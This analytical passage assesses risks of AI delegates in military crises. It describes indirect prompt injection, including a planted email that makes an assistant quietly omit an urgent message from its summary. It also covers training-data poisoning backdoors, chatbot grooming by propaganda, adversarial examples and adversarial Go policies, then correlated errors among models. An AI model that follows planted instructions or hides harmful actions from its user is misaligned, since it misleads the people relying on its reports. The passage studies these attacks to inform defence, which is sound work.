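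Institutions are meanwhile using AI models as opponents in war games with human players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game about the Arctic in which an AI-run Russia faced human players from NATO states. The designers gave the models Russian priorities and limits, and concluded that AI could sustain the role of an adversary and put real pressure on the players. An officer who trains against such an opponent may come to expect the real adversary to behave the same way. If the model never makes concessions, the officer may be slow to recognise a genuine offer from Moscow.

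The lack of right answers is a more basic problem. Nobody can grade a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike, because experts disagree about it too. But inconsistency sets a minimum on the number of errors. Suppose that each escalation prompt in the benchmark has a single best answer. All five answers matched on 43% of prompts and exactly four matched on another 24%. Even if three matched on all the rest, and the most common answer was always the best one, the share of wrong answers would be

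$$0.24 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 0.33 \times \tfrac{2}{5} \approx 18\%$$

The true share could be much higher, since a model can give the same bad answer five times. It could also be lower, since two options are sometimes equally good and switching between them then does no harm. Strategists recommend some unpredictability so that a rival cannot plan around a state's next move, but a government following that advice decides in advance which choices to leave to chance. On 11% of the escalation prompts, the models' choices ranged from no escalation to a nuclear threat or strike.

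## Deliberate deception by an adversary

The errors described so far can happen by accident, but a rival can also cause them on purpose. The average error rate is then a much weaker guide to the risk. Users may accept an AI delegate that misreads one image in 1,000 at random, but a rival will look for an image it misreads and present it when the error would do the most harm.

Deception also weakens confirmation by a second source. In the earlier example of two independent sensors and one real attack among 100,000 events, an alarm from both was right 91% of the time in familiar conditions. If an adversary stages just one event among the 100,000 that fools both sensors, the chance that such an alarm is right falls to

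$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.1 + 1} \approx 47\%$$

Here 0.98 is the expected number of real attacks that both sensors detect, 0.1 is the expected number of accidental double alarms, and 1 is the staged event.

A rival can interfere with what a delegate's sensors record, the documents it reads or the data it learned from. The rival can also study the delegate's habits and exploit them without any such interference.

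### False readings from sensors

In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed two NATO warships, one British and one Dutch, leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and sailing almost to the entrance of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. A webcam showed that both ships were still at the quay in Odesa. Someone had falsified the position reports that ships broadcast by radio. An AI delegate that relied on those reports would have reported a serious provocation, but so would a human analyst who did not check the webcam.

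Other false inputs fool only machines. In 2017, researchers at MIT printed a plastic turtle with a specially calculated pattern on its shell. People saw a turtle, but a standard image classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles. A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose that it multiplies the brightness *x* of each pixel by a weight *w* and adds up the results to get the score *z* on which its confidence depends. If someone changes every pixel by a tiny amount *ε*, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

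$$\Delta z = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If an image has 100,000 pixels, the average weight is 0.01 and each pixel changes by 0.01, the classifier's score rises by 10. That is enough to move its confidence from under 1% to over 99%, although no single pixel has changed noticeably.

Garcia warns in *AI in military decision-making* that a military system can perform well in tests and then behave unpredictably when an adversary manipulates its inputs. Armed forces do not publish how often their sensors fail this way. The turtle shows that such errors are possible in the physical world, but a system that compares radar, infrared and optical images would be much harder to fool than a single classifier.

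### Hidden instructions in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it analyses as one stream of text. Developers train it to follow only some of that text, but this training does not always work. An adversary can therefore put instructions for the model into an email, web page or file that it will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. If a captured document contains the words "leave this out of your report", a model may follow them. This is one of the clearest cases of an error that people do not make, since an intelligence officer who found those words would point them out to a superior.

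*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI model reads. In a competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack normally counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and then gave its user a final answer with no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. A delegate that summarises incoming reports could be made to omit a warning in the same way.

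Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so they were not running out of ideas. More capable models did not reliably resist better. The models' scores on a science test had a weak and statistically non-significant correlation with the attackers' success, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

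The 0.5% success rate understates the risk in a crisis, because it includes all the failed drafts. An adversary who can practise will discard about 199 drafts and send the one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated a sample of successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had fooled, at least half worked again.

On the other hand, the rules helped the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take. A foreign intelligence service would seldom know this much about a defence ministry's system. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off, and the one model tested both ways, Kimi K2, resisted the attacks slightly better with it on.

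The models in the competition date from late 2025, and there have been signs of progress since. In a collection of previously successful attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, still found that 19.6% of its attacks succeeded on average, though it included small and older models. The attacks also disrupted the models' ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without attacks and 62.6% with them.

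Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing the whole system so that a fooled model can do little damage, for example by keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides on actions. That would keep a planted document from making the system order a ship to move, but the document could still corrupt a summary, and people who read it might then give the order themselves.

### Poisoned training data

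An adversary can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there that give a model a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text,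 then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The largest models were just as vulnerable, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the old assumption, an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the training text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

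A backdoor of this kind could go undetected in a defence ministry's tests, because the model gives normal answers until the trigger appears and nobody can try every possible phrase. An adversary could then choose when to trigger it.

Souly and colleagues showed that the size of the training data is no protection in itself, but they did not show that such an attack would work on a real AI delegate. Their backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to notice. One that subtly distorted an assessment of enemy intentions would be harder to teach and might need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened one. Their models were also small compared with today's leading ones.

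### The dispute over the Pravda network

A government could also publish so much slanted material that models absorb it in training or find it when they search the web. This practice is called LLM grooming (LLM stands for large language model). Many researchers suspect that Russia is doing this through the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put the number of sites at 150, and they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

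The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published by Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this result. It argues that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In the paper's own test of four chatbots, only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

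Nearly all of those citations came in answers to questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are topics with so few reliable sources that a search finds mostly bad ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also found little trace of the network. Of 300 chatbot responses about the war in Ukraine, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. The study concludes that outsiders lack the data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

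NewsGuard's figure probably overstates what ordinary users see. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a lower figure of 24% for May 2025, and even that includes cases in which a chatbot failed to respond. But data voids and grooming can both contribute, as Lawfare argues, because a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. In the first hours of a crisis, such as a clash at sea, there may be almost no reliable reporting, and an official who asks a chatbot which side fired first is asking the kind of narrow question that the chatbots answered worst.

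There is better evidence that state media influence models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely used training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then trained an open model, Llama 2, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers. If the training had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

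Commercial models show a matching pattern. When the same question about China's leaders or institutions was asked in Chinese and in English, human judges found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable in 75% of comparisons. Text in the two languages differs in many ways besides state control, so this result alone does not prove that state control is the cause. It does suggest that two governments could get different pictures of the same leadership from one model because their officials write in different languages. China wrote most of the state-controlled material to influence people, and its influence on models may be a side effect.

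Developers can remove known propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers excluded the Pravda sites and other Russian domains under EU sanctions. The developers knew of no earlier model that had done this.

### Exploitable habits and the Go programs

A rival can also defeat an AI system with only legitimate moves, by exploiting a weakness in its judgment. The best demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public and far better than any human player. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

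The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it, a threat that an ordinary player would see coming. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More computation helped only partly, as KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without using a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked version of KataGo.

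KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the trick to its training. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again along with two others. One was to train attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds, and the other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a different one. The table shows how newly trained attackers did when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

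| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the attack to training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring trick. A human player would find these variants about equally easy to handle, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

Go has fixed rules, a visible board and a clear winner, so an attacker can play an enormous number of practice games and learn from every result. A government can't practise a real confrontation that way, but it could run thousands of simulated ones against a copy of a rival's delegate. It might look for habits like GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games, which it could exploit by pressing hard early and settling before any deadline.

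### How this differs from deceiving people

Deception in war is ancient, and the Allies used it on a large scale before the Normandy landings of June 1944. They invented an army group in south-east England, using dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and double agents, to convince Germany that the main invasion would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings. Intercepted German messages gave the Allies some idea of whether the story was working, but they had no way to test different versions on Hitler before choosing one. Once the Germans understood the trick, it had little further use.

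An adversary can rehearse against a model in private. Anyone can download an open-weight model or rent access to a commercial one. Wang and colleagues needed only to give KataGo positions and record its responses, without seeing inside its network or changing it. An AI delegate's owners would not see the failed attempts, which might have warned them.

A trick that has worked on a model may work again, because the model does not learn from the experience until someone retrains it. Repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models show that reusing a trick is far from certain to succeed, but it works often enough to be useful to an adversary.

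A trick may work on a model that the adversary has never tried. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An adversary who cannot get a copy of a secret delegate would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant public model. Attacks transferred less well in Go, where Wang's adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other leading programs, although people have since used the trick to beat several.

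The owner of a delegate can make rehearsal harder by keeping secret which model version it runs and changing that version often. The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of their public release, which would make some old attacks obsolete. But a rival could start practising on the same model the day it is released, weeks before American officers use it.

### Provocation by a third party

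The deceiver could also be a third party that provokes two states into fighting each other, which is called a catalytic war. Cold War strategists worried about this, and the political scientist James Johnson has applied the idea to AI. According to the Arms Control Association, Johnson argues that the third party could be a state without nuclear weapons or a non-state group. NTI's *Risky Business* lists some of the means Johnson has in mind, including AI-enhanced cyberattacks that manipulate information or damage early-warning satellites and radars.

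Johnson's main example in *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war* (Modern War Institute) is a hoax from 2016. A website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then denied the report. The hoax shows that a crude fake can reach a minister in a nuclear-armed state, but it came nowhere near causing a war. The two countries were not in a crisis, and neither prepared its forces.

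AI makes such fakes cheaper and more convincing. AI Frontiers reports that they have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. AI delegates would add to the danger, because a provocateur could rehearse against them and might need to fool only one side. Suppose a planted report leads one state's delegate to recommend a higher alert, and the government agrees. The other state's sensors then detect real preparations for war. From then on, each side is reacting to genuine evidence, and checking the latest reports will not reveal that the first one was false.

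A third party would still face serious obstacles. It would have to act at a moment of high tension, and its story would have to remain believable when both governments checked their other sources or their leaders spoke directly. States in a crisis also have good reason to ask who would gain from a war. Catalytic war has remained a theory through eight decades of nuclear weapons, which suggests it is difficult to cause, though no one could try it on AI delegates until recently.

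### AI as a detector of deception

AI can also help expose deception. A deceiver has to keep a false story consistent across many sources, and software can compare far more of them than any team of analysts can. The 2016 hoax claimed to quote Israel's defence minister but named a man who had left that office months earlier. Asif apparently did not check, but a current language model with web access would very likely detect the error in seconds.

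The benefit can be large. Suppose that a false story has to pass ten independent checks, each of which has a 30% chance of exposing it. The story survives all ten with a probability of

$$(1-0.3)^{10} \approx 2.8\%$$

But if the deceiver has a copy of the detector and can try 100 different stories on it, the chance that at least one passes every check is about 94%. The detector therefore protects well only against a deceiver who cannot test stories on it first, so its owners have a strong reason to keep both the detector and the sources it compares secret.

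Experience with defences against hidden instructions supports the same conclusion. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have beaten defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero. In the Go experiments, training a program to resist a known attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. That is some comfort against an adversary with little money, but a major power could easily afford it.

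Of the 34 chatbot answers that cited a Pravda site, only four used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to a disinformation campaign. The rest presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which might be enough to keep a false story in circulation during a crisis.

A detector can also wrongly reject true reports, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Maduro. An adversary could exploit this by making real events look staged, for example by releasing obvious fakes alongside genuine footage of an attack. AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese war games have rehearsed battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other side's AI perceives, and detectors would be natural targets.

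AI detection is most useful when it adds to human judgment, because people and AI systems make different mistakes. A child would recognize the turtle that a classifier misidentifies, and a current model would probably detect the AWD News hoax that fooled a minister. Deceiving both is much harder than deceiving either alone, as long as the officer examines the evidence as well as the AI's output.

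## Shared blind spots when rivals use similar models

A second model may catch far fewer of a model's errors than an officer checking its work would, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions. If two rival governments rely on such models, both may misread an event that neither of them caused, and neither will get a more accurate interpretation from the other. However, governments whose models make similar errors should disagree less about who would win a war, which makes a settlement easier to reach.

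### Why models from different developers err alike

The large developers all train on the public web, so their models learn from many of the same articles, forums and reference works. If many websites repeat a false figure for a missile's range, models from several companies may repeat it too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about models that check each other's software, gives this overlap as one reason different brand names are weak evidence that models are independent. Developers also start from the same base models and compete on the same tests.

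Developers often adapt open-weight models, and the adapted version keeps most of what the original learned, including its mistakes. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Developers can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. The new model can learn the other's errors too, because nothing in the training marks which answers are wrong. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the major companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones. Distilling another company's model is more contentious. In February 2026, according to a memo from Fudan University, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude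 to improve their own models.

Training methods can also make models' errors more alike. Most developers use some form of preference training, in which a model learns to give the kind of answer that raters liked better. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this step, running several copies of each version on the same questions and measuring how strongly the copies' errors correlated. Preference training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one.

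That experiment shows that preference training makes copies of one model more uniform, but it does not show that the training makes different companies' models more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a result consistent with that second effect. Better models tended to make more similar mistakes, and this tendency was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

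Some questions have a tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An ambiguous troop movement might also have a tempting wrong interpretation, which rival states' models could share.

### Related models in Chinese and American military use

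ChatBIT is the best-documented link between a Chinese military project and an American model. The Japan Times (2024) reported that six researchers from institutions including two under China's Academy of Military Science had built it on Llama 2 13B, an open model from the American company Meta. According to GZERO Media, its intended uses included intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decision-making. A research paper listing these uses is not evidence that the army ever adopted the system.

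AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one case, researchers in a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside Chinese military networks. In another, researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a system that monitors social media. These tasks are narrow, and a model that learned to summarise code from GPT-3.5 would not necessarily interpret an ultimatum as GPT-3.5 would.

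The Chinese armed forces seem to rely mainly on domestic companies for general-purpose models. A dozen military tenders from 2025 mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents over six months that ask for DeepSeek-based tools. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also reports requests for models from Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judges it very likely that the Chinese military has also used models from Meta and OpenAI.

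If Chinese developers distil American models, a model labelled as domestic may still derive partly from an American one. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that the Chinese military and police already use models partly distilled from Western ones, and warns that these models may have lost the originals' safeguards. Two models related in this way could share factual errors and still behave differently in a crisis, since models already differ widely in how readily they escalate. Chinese officials and companies dispute much of this. Moonshot, for example, denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

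On the American side, the Department of War wants the newest commercial models in service within weeks. CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026) links to a Wired article about the interest of the US military and its contractors in OpenAI's open-weight models. It is plausible, then, that the two countries' systems will derive partly from the same models, but this does not establish which model either government would consult in a confrontation. Evidence about how similar different companies' models are is therefore more useful.

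### Measurements of shared error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. The first test covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a test collection run by Stanford University. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong picks would match a third of the time, but the models' picks matched 60% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 open models and up to ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

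Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, but only by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 points in the second collection. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company.

Goel and colleagues looked at the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so they subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

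$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The scores rose with accuracy, and changing the type of neural network did not seem to lower them much.

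Joint errors can become rarer even as two models' errors become more similar, because better models make fewer errors. Suppose that two models each err in 10% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.4. By the formula given earlier for two judges, both are wrong together in 4.6% of cases. If their successors err in 5% of cases with a correlation of 0.7, joint errors fall to 3.6%. But the second model is now also wrong in 72% of the cases where the first is wrong, up from 46%, so a government that upgrades both models gets better answers but a less useful check on them.

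Forecasting is closer to what an AI delegate would do in a crisis. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. All three models were both very confident and right on 27% of the questions, so some of the outcomes were probably in their training data. Excluding those questions raised the average correlation only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78.

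These correlations are less striking than they look, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. If two people who know nothing make independent guesses scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the answers turn out to be yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research on different questions. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared fault.

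Spiro also asked whether people had started to copy the models. On 179 questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no further than one would expect from people learning the truth. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The community was also far more accurate than any of the models, so its members had little reason to copy them.

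Before ChatGPT existed, people overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics as the models later did. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. If the inference is right, many of the errors the models share came from people, and two rival governments would get the same human biases from software that both regard as impartial.

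### The objection from question difficulty

Even unrelated models have correlated errors when some questions are harder than others. If half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, two unrelated models that each get 1% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong will have an error correlation of about 0.32, because both do badly on the hard half.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and Goel had used and allowed for difficulty. They assumed that the probability of a right answer depends only on a model's ability θ, a question's difficulty *d*, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, *a*:

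$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a\,\theta + d)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A higher *d* means an easier question. Any correlation that remained after fitting this formula would be a sign of real similarity between models. Most of the original correlation disappeared after the fit, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

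Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent. Their method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so it counts a blind spot shared by all the models as a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a good deal in common, they found almost no excess correlation. They found more as they added models from other companies. For Helm, they leave open whether the models are independent or the method is counting their shared blind spots as difficulty. They did find real similarities between related models in the collection of open models, where clusters matched developers and model families better than skills.

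When two models misread the same radar track, the damage is the same whether the track was hard to read or both models had learned from the same bad examples, but the cause affects the remedy. If the track was hard to read, buying the second model from another company will not help, and human analysts may well misread it too. If the models learned from the same bad examples, a person or a conventional sensor could still catch the error.

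### What a panel of judges is worth

A government might consult several models and average their estimates. If *N* judges have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

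$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (10/7.12). Even a panel of unlimited size would be equivalent to only about 1.5 (1/0.68).

Begin and colleagues measured that correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, averaged over four model families. Between models from different families it was 0.40, so ten such models count as about 2.2 independent ones. They also let ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another in a market, where the price should reflect their combined judgment. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone. Markets with 5 to 40 copies did about equally well. The models were small, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the correlations may be higher than usual.

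Larger models from more companies gave a similar result. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven American, Chinese and French developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The two models with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more alike.

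When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas the rate for independent judges of the same quality would have been about 0.02%. A minister who hears that nine systems agree could easily mistake their agreement for near-certainty.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. The comparison probably makes people look better than they are, because the right answer was defined as the majority choice of 100 annotators, and the ten votes came from those same annotators. Ten officials in one ministry, who share the same training and read the same cables, would surely be worth fewer independent votes.

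Two smaller studies cover other tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) tested five models on sorting software packages. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, which is perhaps the closest of these tasks to guessing the size of an enemy force. The table applies the formula to each study.

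| Study | Task | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, same model | Telling true answers from false ones | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues, different families | Telling true answers from false ones | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | Sorting software packages | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
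| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In the Colombian law test, a vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

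Using a second model as a checker has the same problem. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to answers from models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the same material in multiple-choice form. Using a checker from a different developer may not help. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from Google's Gemma family shared as many errors with a Qwen model as another Qwen model did. Pairing a model that rarely gave a firm verdict with one that usually did worked better.

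*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on everyday calculations and concluded that their failures are only partly shared. When Begin and colleagues mixed two model families in their market, they gained the equivalent of almost one extra independent judge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation directly, and again after every update. A government can do that with its own models, but it cannot measure how closely they resemble a rival's secret ones.

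### One harmless event, two misreadings

Suppose a third country's weather balloon drifts over a disputed strait. Two rival states each have an AI delegate with a 5% chance of mistaking the balloon for the other side's reconnaissance before an attack. The table shows how the correlation between the two delegates' errors changes the possible outcomes.

| Error correlation | Both misread it | Only one misreads it | At least one misreads it |
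|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 9.75% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 5.7% | 7.85% |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | 2.85% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

When the two sides' errors have a correlation of 0.7, a false alarm on at least one side is about a third less likely than if the errors were independent, but false alarms on both sides are 14 times as likely.

When only one state misreads the balloon, the other can still calm the situation by sharing its radar data, keeping its ships in port or telephoning. If errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the rival of a state that has misread the balloon has read it correctly. With a correlation of 0.7, this chance falls to 28.5%. When both misread it, both raise their alert level, and each sees the other's preparations as proof that it was right.

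Similar models raise the overall risk of fighting only if fighting is more than twice as likely when both states misread a crisis as when only one does. This is because each percentage point that correlated errors add to the chance of both states misreading it removes two points from the chance of only one doing so. The condition seems likely to hold where an alert on one side tends to provoke an alert on the other, and less likely to hold where one frightened government would strike at once, whatever its rival did.

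Similar models could also make it harder for others to correct the mistake. A government that doubts its own assessment often asks an ally. If the ally's analysts have put the question to a closely related model, their reply adds little confirmation, even though it comes from another government. A mediator using the same model would have the same problem. Similar models would also help a third party that wanted to provoke a war, since a fake that fools one rival's model would be more likely to fool the other's.

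### Mutual optimism in Fearon's bargaining model

Shared error seems less harmful when the two sides are arguing about who would win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides could have kept. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the two sides would lose *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> by fighting. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a war, so it prefers any larger share of the territory to fighting. B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it prefers to let A have any share below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides prefer any division between these limits to war, and the width of the range equals their combined losses from fighting, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

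If the sides disagree about *p*, the range can vanish. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *p*<sub>B</sub> be B's estimate of that same chance. No settlement satisfies both sides if

$$p_A - p_B > c_A + c_B$$

This mutual optimism is strong enough to prevent peace. For example, if the joint cost of war is 0.2, no deal is possible when A gives itself a 70% chance of winning and B thinks A has only a 45% chance.

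Now suppose that both estimates scatter around the true value with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.15. The gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.15√(2(1 − *r*)), so the chance that no settlement exists is

$$P = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{0.15\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

With independent errors this is about 17%. With a correlation of 0.8 it falls to about 2%, even though neither side's estimate is more accurate. If both sides badly overrate A, B gives up more than it needed to instead of fighting. The example leaves out the human tendency to favour one's own side, which would widen the gap between the two estimates.

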